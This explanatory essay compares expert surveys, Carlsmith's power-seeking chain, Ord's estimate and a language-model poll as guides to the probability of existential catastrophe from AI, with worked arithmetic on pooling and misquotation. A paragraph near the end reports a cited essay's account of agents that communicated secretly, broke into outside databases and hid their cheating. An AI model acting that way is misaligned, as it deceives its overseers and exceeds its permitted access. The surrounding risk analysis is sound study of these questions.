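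The largest disagreement is about when AI research will be automated. In 2016, ESPAI respondents with first degrees from North America put it 124 years away, around 2140, while the AI Futures forecasters now expect it in 2027. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong by more than half a century. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the survey, because the AI Futures model had ten more years of data. But if METR is even roughly right that AI already speeds up research at a leading company, 2140 was a very poor estimate.

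No fair test exists for the probability of catastrophe. The closest alternative is to compare the estimates people give in a single step with those they give when they work through a model.

### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them. He calls these APS systems. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

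0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

About a year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy invited reviewers to estimate the probabilities in the same chain, and Good Judgment later recruited 21 superforecasters to do the same. The table compares Carlsmith's answers with those of two reviewers, Eli Lifland and Ben Garfinkel, and with the superforecasters' final medians from May 2023.

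| Step | Carlsmith | Lifland | Garfinkel | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 30% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 75% | 15% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 50% | 25% |
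| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 75% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |

Lifland's overall figure is about 74 times Garfinkel's, although they differ by no more than a factor of five on any of the six steps, and by less than a factor of three on most. The overall gap is much larger because the differences multiply.

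The estimates in all 12 public reviews range from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The middle half lies between about 0.5% and 21%. In the 2024 ESPAI, where respondents just entered a number, the middle half ran from 1% to 25%. These results show no sign that working through a model reduces disagreement, although the 12 reviewers were invited and are not a random sample.

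The chain is more useful for finding where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The superforecasters' first three answers multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They were more convinced than he was that dangerous systems would be built, and much more confident that people would contain the damage. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project disagreed about much the same things. Part of the remaining gap is about values, since the last step is whether losing human control would be a catastrophe. If the superforecasters had given Carlsmith's 95% on that step, the product of their medians would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

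People who fill in such a chain sometimes give a higher overall estimate than their answers imply. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Another's multiply to about 0.007%, but their overall estimate was 5%. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, and he gave 65%. These people may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out, or they may not have fully imagined each earlier step coming true before answering the next.

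Soares and Lifland both object that the structure pushes estimates down. Multiplying six probabilities produces a small number unless most of them are close to 100%, and people rarely give answers that extreme. A model could instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control, and someone who gave each of them 80% would get only a 26% chance of safety. An official who wants to use a model to make her judgment more rigorous should try both versions. If the answers differ widely, her figures are not yet stable enough to use.

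Carlsmith's 5% estimate equals the median on ESPAI's general question in 2022 and 2023, but this is partly a coincidence because the two are defined differently. Carlsmith covers only power-seeking AI and only the period to 2070. ESPAI's loss-of-control question is closer in content, though it has no time limit, and its median was 10% in both years.

### How far models and surveys depend on each other

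When Carlsmith estimated the date of APS systems, he listed the 2016 ESPAI results alongside Cotra's model and Metaculus forecasts, although he advised against giving much weight to the survey's specific numbers. His preferred definition of advanced capability is also almost the same as ESPAI's definition of HLMI.

Explicit models also influence forecasters. The background documents for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cited Carlsmith's estimate alongside a 10% estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. One participant suspected that others had treated these as the most pessimistic respectable figures and were reluctant to go above them. ESPAI respondents could have read the same models, but the median was still 5% among those who had thought little about the subject. The models probably influenced the survey answers less than they influenced the tournament experts' answers.

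The modellers are a small group who share estimates. Cotra now works at METR, whose report was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision, and the project's August inputs included a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. When the modellers arrive at similar dates, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

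The official risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose researchers would have put the risk at 5%, but they read a new model and double their odds, so the next survey reports 9.5%. If she starts from that figure and doubles the odds again because she finds the same model convincing, she reaches about 17%. AI Impacts could help her avoid this by asking respondents which forecasts they had read and publishing the answers of those who had read none.

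## How existential-risk estimates use survey figures

Some estimates of existential risk use a survey figure as an input, so they change when the figure does. Others use it to check a number reached another way. Many writers cite survey figures only to show that AI researchers take the danger seriously. An official who wants to combine several estimates needs to know how each one uses survey figures, because some may already include the survey's results.

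### Toby Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years at about one in ten. That is more than half of his one-in-six estimate for all causes combined. He explained the arithmetic in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He gave a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity in that time, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future:

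0.50 × 0.20 = 10%

Ord's 50% estimate rests partly on surveys. He said it reflected his own knowledge of AI and also matched the typical answers of AI experts and the public. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a forum post that reproduces his book's main pages on AI, includes the survey result he started from, the 2016 ESPAI forecast, which gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Ord warns readers to interpret the forecast with care, as a measure of what experts find plausible and not of when such AI will arrive. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an adapted extract in Nautilus, keeps the survey as "our starting point" but leaves out the warning.

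Ord's 50% chance by 2120 was more cautious than the respondents' forecast for HLMI, which had already reached 50% by 2061. It was slightly bolder than their 2016 forecast for FAOL, which did not reach 50% until the 2130s. The choice of question could also change the risk estimate. On Adamczewski's figures, the chance by 2110 in the 2023 forecasts was 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL. Multiplying these by Ord's 20% gives risks of 16% and 10%.

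The 20% is Ord's own judgment. He argues that humans control their future because of their intelligence, and that the people trying to align AI with human values find the task extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. ESPAI's five-way question has a similar subject, the long-run effects of HLMI, assuming it exists. Ord quotes the 2016 median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, but only as evidence that concern about AI is not a fringe position. Using it in place of the 20% would have given 0.50 × 5% = 2.5%, a quarter of his published estimate.

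His judgment about control also affects the result much more than the survey does. Even if smarter-than-human AI were certain to arrive, his estimate would only double. But in the interview, he suggested that a reasonable starting figure for the chance of losing control could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. With a 50% chance of arrival, that range gives a risk of 2.5% to 47.5%.

Ord writes in the book that each of his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, and he told 80,000 Hours that a figure of 2% would not be very different from his own 10%. By Bayes' rule, evidence would move someone from 2% to 10% if it were about 5.4 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

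*Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020), a hostile review from the Washington Legal Foundation, describes Ord's derivation as "a hunch, a survey of hunches, and some speculation". This describes the ingredients fairly but overstates the survey's importance. Ord had his own reasons for the 50%, and the survey mainly reassured him that other people would find it reasonable.

### Later uses

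McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, weighs the advantages and disadvantages of delaying superintelligent AI. A delay gives researchers more time to make such AI safe, but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. McAleese lists three figures for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe: 18% from Müller and Bostrom's poll, 5% from the 2016 ESPAI and 10% from Ord. He finds Ord's figure reasonable.

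None of the three goes directly into his calculation, so the survey figures serve as a check. He starts from his own guess of a 50% risk if someone built superintelligence in 2022, chosen as a value between Ord's 10% and the 90% he thought possible without any safety research. He then assumes that about 50 years of research would bring the risk close to zero, so each year of delay reduces it by about one percentage point.

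Survey figures would have changed the result considerably if used as an input. If McAleese had started from ESPAI's 5% and kept the 50 years, each year of delay would reduce AI risk by only 0.1 percentage points. On Ord's figures, all risks other than AI total just under 7% over the century, or about 0.067 points a year if spread evenly. Even if a safe superintelligence removed all of them, delay would still be worthwhile, but it would avert only about 1.5 times as much risk as it added, instead of 15 times. A modest error in any of the other inputs could then reverse the conclusion.

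In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) use a survey figure as an illustration. They report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 14.4% on average, then list estimates by 12 well-known people, ranging from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). They conclude that the danger deserves serious attention, but do not use the numbers in any calculation.

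The list is a collection of public statements, several by people who do not do AI research, and not a sample of the survey's answers. The median of the 12 estimates is 20% and the mean is about 38%, if one takes the middle of each range and treats "more than 80%" as 80%. The people on the list are therefore much more worried than ESPAI's respondents, perhaps because people with striking opinions are more likely to state them publicly.

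An online commenter on a draft called *Public Explainer on AI as an Existential Risk* advised the writer to replace a 10% estimate by the staff of 80,000 Hours with something that looked more like a paper, suggesting either Carlsmith's model or the survey median of 5%. The commenter treated an organisation's opinion, a chain of probabilities and a survey as interchangeable. This does little harm when the only purpose is to show that serious people are worried, but it becomes a problem when a later reader takes the number from the explainer and uses it in a calculation.

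### Common misquotations

AI Impacts' survey results spread widely. AI Impacts says its paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. As other people repeat the figures, they leave out much of the original wording.

Disempowerment is the detail most often left out when survey figures are cited. Grey and Segerie describe ESPAI's mean of 14.4% as the risk of extinction within 100 years, citing Wikipedia among their sources, but ESPAI's extinction question also counts disempowerment. They don't give the median, which was 5% for the version of the question with a hundred-year limit.

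Ord's estimate has been misreported in the same way. He told 80,000 Hours that he was not claiming AI was an extinction risk, since an AI system that took control might have reasons to keep people alive. The Washington Legal Foundation nevertheless presents his one-in-ten estimate as the chance that AI will kill us. One online bibliography lists the interview as Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, with an AI-generated abstract that changes his one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe to a one-in-six chance of human extinction.

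This mistake can be expensive in a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose an official multiplies 5% by a world population of eight billion and gets 400 million expected deaths. If only a fifth of the 5% represents extinction, expected deaths fall to 80 million, and a safety programme that seemed worth $100 billion for the lives it saved would be worth $20 billion. The fifth is an invented figure, because AI Impacts has not asked respondents to separate extinction from disempowerment. The official would also have to put a value on preventing disempowerment, which may be very high but is not a number of deaths.

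Small changes in wording can matter too. AI Impacts wrote in a post, which DailyAI reproduced, that about a third to a half of respondents gave "over 10%". In their paper, Grace and colleagues report those shares for *at least* 10%. Many respondents probably answered exactly 10%, which would make the share above 10% smaller.

Publication dates can also mislead readers. Grace and colleagues posted their paper on the 2023 survey in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025. A reader who sees "Grace et al., 2025" may assume the answers date from 2025, but the researchers gave them in October 2023. AI Impacts had meanwhile run another round, in which the median for the general extinction question doubled. Writers can avoid this confusion by giving the year the survey was conducted.

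An existential-risk estimate can also rest on an old survey round. Anyone who quotes Ord's 10% in 2026 is relying partly on what researchers thought in 2016. The effect is limited, because earlier dates for HLMI could at most double his result. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but that hardly affects a forecast for a whole century. Later writers can also misstate survey figures. McAleese gives the 2016 survey's date for HLMI as 2066, five years too late, probably because he rounded 45 years up to 50.

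### Multiplying by the chance of HLMI twice

An analyst can multiply ESPAI's five-way answers by the probability that HLMI arrives, because respondents were asked to assume it will. Doing the same with the general extinction question would be a mistake, because that question covers any future AI advances and respondents have already allowed for the possibility that HLMI never arrives.

Suppose a respondent thinks, like Ord, that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does. She should answer 20% to a question that assumes HLMI, and 10% to one that does not. An analyst who multiplies the 20% by 50% gets the respondent's overall estimate of 10%, but one who multiplies the 10% by 50% gets 5%, half the respondent's estimate.

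The table applies this to the mean answers from 2023, with an 80% chance that HLMI arrives.

| Question | Mean answer | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 9% | 0.80 × 9% | 7.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, no assumption | 16.2% | None needed | 16.2% |
| The same, multiplied by mistake | 16.2% | 0.80 × 16.2% | 13.0% |

The 2023 medians would make the mistake hard to notice. Both questions had a median of 5%, so an analyst who confused them would still get 4%.

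McAleese's list mixes conditional and unconditional figures. The 18% and 5% are conditional on HLMI existing, whereas Ord's 10% includes the chance that it does not. Multiplying the survey figures by Ord's 50% gives 9%, which is close to his estimate, and 2.5%, which is far below it.

Even a correct multiplication leaves something out. The full sum is

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe if no HLMI)

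The five-way question gives no estimate for the last term, which covers disasters caused by weaker AI. To reconcile the two means, that term would have to raise the total from 7.2% to 16.2%. If HLMI has a 20% chance of never arriving, this would require a 45% probability of catastrophe without HLMI, five times the probability with it. Hardly anyone can believe that weaker AI is so much more dangerous, so the discrepancy must come mainly from how people respond to the two questions. An analyst who uses only one of them should say so.

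Multiplying medians causes a further error. If three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 50% and 20% chance, and put the risk if it arrives at 20%, 5% and 10% respectively, their overall estimates are 18%, 2.5% and 2%, with a median of 2.5%. But multiplying the median chance of HLMI (50%) by the median risk (10%) gives 5%. Multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median avoids this error. In 2023, at least 1,640 of the 2,778 respondents must have answered both the HLMI question and the five-way question, so AI Impacts has enough data to do this.

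### Counting the same evidence twice

Estimates also overlap when one forecaster has read another's work. Ord used the 2016 survey, and the background documents for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cited Ord. Someone who averages ESPAI, Ord and the tournament as three separate sources gives the researchers' opinions some weight in all three.

The overlap is only partial. Ord supplied the 20% himself, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is so far below his figure that they can't simply have copied it. But nobody knows exactly how much the survey influenced each number, so an analyst has no formula for removing that influence. She can at least leave out estimates that add little evidence of their own, such as an article that quotes the ESPAI median and agrees with it.

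### Pooling researchers with superforecasters

Suppose the official decides to combine ESPAI's 2024 median of 10% with the superforecasters' 0.38%. A simple average is about 5.2%. She could instead average the logarithms of the odds, which is the geometric mean of odds with weights added. If the survey's median is p, the superforecasters' is q and the survey has weight w, the pooled probability r satisfies

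log(r ÷ (1 − r)) = w × log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + (1 − w) × log(q ÷ (1 − q))

With equal weights, the result is about 2.0%. The table shows what happens as she changes the weights.

| Weight on the survey | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| 75% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The same two medians can therefore produce estimates anywhere from 0.5% to 9%. When the official pools them, she still chooses between researchers and superforecasters by setting the weights. Equal weights are also a choice, and they still give her two answers that differ by a factor of 2.6.

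The larger problem is that the two groups answered different questions. ESPAI's general question includes disempowerment and has no deadline, while the superforecasters forecast only extinction or near-extinction by 2100. The official can match the questions more closely by using ESPAI's hundred-year version, which had a median of 5% in 2023. If she again assumes that a fifth of this represents literal extinction, she pools 1% with the superforecasters' 0.38%. The simple average is then 0.69% and the log-odds average 0.62%. Matching the questions lowers the simple average more than sevenfold and makes the choice of averaging rule almost irrelevant, but the result depends on a fraction she had to invent.

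Pooling is much easier when everyone answers the same question. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters both estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both pooling rules give 66%. Such an event is far from an existential catastrophe, so this figure cannot replace the others, but the example suggests that analysts should look for identical questions before worrying about which formula to use.

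### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk put the general extinction question from the 2023 ESPAI, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). He queried each model five times at every level of reasoning it offered. The 3,330 queries cost about $35 in total, less than AI Impacts pays one human respondent.

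| | Language models | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Such close agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it would be among independent experts, because developers train the models on much the same text, including published estimates of AI risk. Averaging n answers with an average correlation of c is about as useful as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c) independent answers. If the correlation is 0.9, which is only a guess, the answers of 241 models are about as useful as 1.1 independent answers.

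Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the training data, including expert polls, and developers' choices in aligning the models. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the explanations, and he notes that they may have appeared more often in reasoning he did not analyse. Extra reasoning barely changed the estimates, as one would expect if the models were repeating a familiar number instead of working one out.

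The models were probably not repeating ESPAI's answer to this question, which would have been 5% or 16.2%. Most of them also can't have learned the 10% median from AI Impacts' paper on the 2024 survey, which came out in September 2026, about six months after the models' median release date. They more likely blended many published figures. Ord's estimate is 10%, and so was the 2023 median for ESPAI's question about loss of control.

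More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens gave 7.0%, while one priced at $16 gave 13.2%. Expensive models are usually more capable, so their estimates may reflect a more accurate picture of what AI can do. But they may also retain more of the literature on AI risk, much of which comes from people who are worried about it. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, which is some evidence against the estimates rising with capability.

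The prompt may also have influenced the answers. Kauk asked each model to choose the most likely cause of a catastrophe from four options, with examples such as bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI systems that seek power. The same message also asked for the probability, whereas ESPAI's respondents saw no such list with their probability question. Repeating the test without the examples would show whether they raised the estimates.

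An official who already uses ESPAI should not treat the models' 10% as a second opinion. Averaging it with the researchers' 5% would give 7.5%, but the increase might come entirely from figures she had already considered or rejected. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar answers when developers withhold published estimates from their training. Similar answers would be the first good sign that the models add information beyond those estimates. Chatbots could also start to influence the surveys, if researchers consult one before answering a future survey.

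## Reasons for and against starting from a survey

The accuracy the official needs from a survey figure depends on how she will use it. If she only wants to show that AI risk deserves study, a figure of 10% could be ten times too high and still support her point, because a 1% chance of losing humanity's future also deserves study. If she wants a first estimate to revise as she learns more, the researchers have to be better informed than the other people whose estimates she could start from, and she needs some idea of how far wrong they might be. A cost-benefit calculation needs the most accuracy, since a threefold error can make a wasteful policy look worthwhile.

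### Showing that researchers are worried

As Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ, the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, even if the exact numbers are unreliable. The public therefore can't take reassurance from the idea that nobody in the field is worried.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses the 2024 survey in a similar way, against the theory that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their share prices or get competitors banned. He points out that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and over half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Non-response makes it uncertain whether over half of all researchers would agree, but Alexander's argument doesn't need a majority. Portfolio reports that 1,489 people answered some version of the question, so about 760 gave at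 least 10%, regardless of what non-respondents think.

People have worried about many technologies that turned out to be harmless, and worry is not evidence of danger. But Grace concludes only that the subject needs serious investigation, and even Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a leading critic of the probabilities, accepts that. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, he includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and says he is glad that people are researching them.

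A survey can show that researchers are concerned without asking them for probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### Deferring to people who know more

An official who wants a first estimate needs a stronger argument, and the usual one is about deference:

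1. On a question that she can't judge well herself, she should trust people who know more about it.
2. AI researchers know more about AI risk than she does.
3. She should therefore start from their probability and not from her own.

The philosopher John Hardwig defended the first premise in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that nobody has time to check the evidence for most of what they believe, so trusting an expert is often more rational than thinking for oneself.

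Philosophers who study disagreement between peers (people who are equally well informed and reason equally well) have given further reasons to start from a survey. David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, neither can reasonably favour her own answer just because it is hers. Adam Elga (2007) argues that a peer's opinion deserves as much weight as one's own. If so, the opinion of someone better informed presumably deserves more.

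Thomas Kelly (2005) disagrees. He thinks how well each person reasoned on this occasion also matters, so the friend who did the sum correctly has a better reason for her answer than the other has for his. Someone like Carlsmith, who spent months on AI risk, could use this argument to keep his own estimate when thousands of researchers give different answers after a few minutes' thought. The argument does not help an official who has not studied the evidence.

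The second premise is much weaker. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five things a layperson can check: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track record. ESPAI respondents do badly on most of them. They don't have to give arguments for their numbers, and they disagree widely. They have all published at a leading venue, but on machine learning rather than catastrophes. Their interests could bias them in either direction, since a researcher may want her field to seem important or harmless. They have a mixed record of predicting which tasks AI will master and no record of predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe.

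Deference works better if the official divides the question into parts. She could defer to researchers on how soon AI will reach a given level of ability and on how hard AI will be to control, and consult other people about how governments will respond. But respondents to the extinction question give a single probability that covers all of these parts.

### A figure the user did not choose

Individual experts disagree widely. Alexander lists Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, at "50/50" soon after AI reaches human level, Daniel Kokotajlo at about 80%, and Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried. An official who chooses among them can get almost any number she wants, and her readers can't tell whether she chose an expert for his judgment or his conclusion. AI Impacts publishes its survey method, and thousands of people gave their answers before she needed them. Starting from the survey therefore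 removes one opportunity to cheat, even unknowingly.

Without such a rule, reports of an estimate can misstate who made it and what period it covers. The L.A. Times took the 10% in its headline from one Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, but the article's summary attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". The summary also changes his "within the next decade" to "this decade", which could cut the period by more than half.

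A forecaster who starts from a survey still has some choice about which number to use. In 2023, she could have reported 5% or 16.2% for the same question, depending on whether she used the median or the mean. She can remove most of this choice by deciding in advance to use, say, the median answer to the general question in the latest round. Even if she doesn't, 5% and 16.2% are much closer together than LeCun's and Kokotajlo's estimates.

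### No base rate to start from

AI catastrophe has no past frequency to use as a base rate, so every other starting point also relies on somebody's judgment. An official therefore can't reject the survey merely because its figures are guesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain why AI existential risk is hard to estimate by comparing it with the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these reveals anything about whether people will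 build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The lack of a base rate weakens the alternatives to the survey, but it doesn't make the survey more accurate. An official could just as well start from a range, such as 0.1% to 30%, or refuse to use a number. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, seems torn between these options. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said of the risk that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and in the same interview called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate".

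### Intuition without feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the errors of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes among firefighters and nurses, agreed on when to trust it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment has to be regular enough for available clues to predict what will happen, and people need the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while people who forecast politics decades ahead meet neither. By this standard, AI researchers' intuitions about the probability of an AI catastrophe are not trustworthy, because no researcher has seen one or had the chance to practise predicting them with feedback.

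This is a good argument against relying on the figure, but not a reason to prefer an official's own guess, since her intuition fails the same test. So do superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk and the guesses that modellers use as inputs. The argument does weaken the case for deference, because people can know a lot about a subject without having had any chance to learn how to predict it. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. This counts against pooling the answers with the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to the most confident respondents.

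They add that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. AI researchers get quick feedback on their experiments, for example, but none on whether humanity will keep control of AI.

Researchers have begun to get feedback on some of the intermediate steps. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents communicated secretly, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating in the Hugging Face incident. It attributes this behavior to training that had rewarded undetected cheating. With enough cases like this, researchers could learn which safeguards fail and how often, but they would still have to agree on how to interpret the cases. The essay's writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and note that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its usual safeguards.

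### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor go further, and argue that governments should not use these probabilities at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. It can do so with past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's proven skill.
3. None of these is available for extinction caused by AI.
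4. Governments should therefore not base policy on the probability of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument to surveys explicitly, writing that polling researchers and publishing the combined numbers is "misinformative" and that policymakers should ignore the results. They also looked at the reasons participants gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and kill everyone by accident. They found nothing wrong with such speculation, but saw no special knowledge in it. They have not backed away from the argument since, and still list the essay among their most important in *At a glance*, an index with entries up to August 2026.

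Part of their case against proven skill is weaker than it looks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that the second never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion questions for the Brier score to reveal, with 95% confidence, that the first is better. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so the luck of the draw swamps the small difference in skill. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions. If ε is the 1% floor, the expected difference between their scores is then ε³/3 per question, with a variance of about ε⁴/3, and the number of questions needed is roughly

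1.645² × (ε⁴/3) ÷ (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1 ÷ ε² ≈ 81,000

Only about 800 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the two forecasters give identical answers to all the rest. A tournament that asked only about rare events could therefore tell them apart with about 800 questions. That is far more than the 38 that had resolved in the 2022 tournament by mid-2025, but possible. Narayanan and Kapoor's better point is that skill at predicting ordinary rare events may not carry over to AI extinction. They note that nobody should believe a forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year, even one with an excellent record on elections.

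The first premise is about legitimacy, so greater accuracy would not fully answer it. A company that has to withdraw a product deserves a better explanation than that half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more. Yet governments sometimes act on expert judgment when the past is a poor guide. On Montserrat, scientists have advised the authorities since the 1990s by pooling volcanologists' probabilities, giving more weight to those who do well on test questions. Those experts had data from other eruptions and found out within weeks or months whether they were right, but ESPAI respondents have neither advantage when they estimate the risk of extinction.

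In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The reply argues, among other things, that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress accurately. This conflicts little with the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check, and nobody can hold a forecaster accountable for a probability of extinction.

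They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, which encourages forecasters to err upwards. They leave out reasons people might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible rule for deciding when a government may use force, but it doesn't give an official a reason to believe that the risk is low.

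### Shared influences and a wide spread

The number of respondents makes ESPAI look more reliable than it is, because researchers are likely to share errors. The essay *red teaming existential risk from ai* argues that experts with the same cognitive biases are a poor substitute for evidence, however many there are. Goldman had similarly argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever he says, a layperson who already knows his opinion learns nothing more from theirs.

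Suppose a typical researcher's odds of catastrophe are wrong by a factor of ten. If the errors were independent, the pooled odds from 1,489 people would typically be wrong by only about 6%. If the correlation between any two people's errors were 0.2, the pooled odds would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.8, so when the pooled figure was 10%, the correct one could easily be anywhere from 4% to 24%. The 0.2 is a guess, and the true correlation can't be estimated from the survey, because an error that everyone shares can't be detected from their answers.

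Researchers may agree because they have all seen the same good evidence rather than because they have copied each other. If so, the correlation between their opinions is harmless. They also disagree more than they would if they were only repeating each other.

But their disagreement is itself a problem, as Hanania argues in response to an article by the economist Scott Sumner on how an outsider should assess the risk. Hanania reasons that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but these experts have no consensus to trust. In one chart from 2022, the estimates run from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. If the spread were exactly even, the median would be 3.2% and the mean 14.5%, so an official who decided to trust "the experts" would still have to choose between two numbers that differ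 by a factor of 4.6.

Grace accepts part of this, writing in the FAQ that predictions this varied must be fairly inaccurate on average, but that this doesn't show whether the group's combined judgment is any good. That is correct, since a crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can be excellent even when most of the individual guesses are poor. But the ox can be weighed to check the average, while researchers who guess at the probability of extinction never find out whether theirs was close.

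The spread is still useful to an official who wants a first estimate, because it shows that she shouldn't hold on to 5% or 10% very firmly. If she has good reason to trust a researcher or model that gives 1% or 25%, she can move a long way toward that figure and stay within the range of ordinary expert opinion.

### Whether every decision involves a guess

Grace replies to people who object to guessing that policymakers can't avoid it, because whenever they decide whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully, they act on a guess about how large its benefits and harms will be.

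Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can avoid most of the guessing by choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would be worth having whether or not AI threatens humanity. An official hardly needs a probability to choose policies like these, so Grace's argument has little force for them.

It has more force when a policy is worthwhile only if the risk is high. Suppose that a long pause in AI development would cost $50 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk, and that the official values eight billion lives at $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion in total. The pause breaks even at a probability p, where

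p × 0.10 × $8,000 trillion = $50 trillion

so p is 6.25%. If she accepts the other figures and rejects the pause, she is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if she refuses to state one. She could also reject it because she thinks it would not reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor take that view, and in fact expect restrictions on AI development to make matters worse. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

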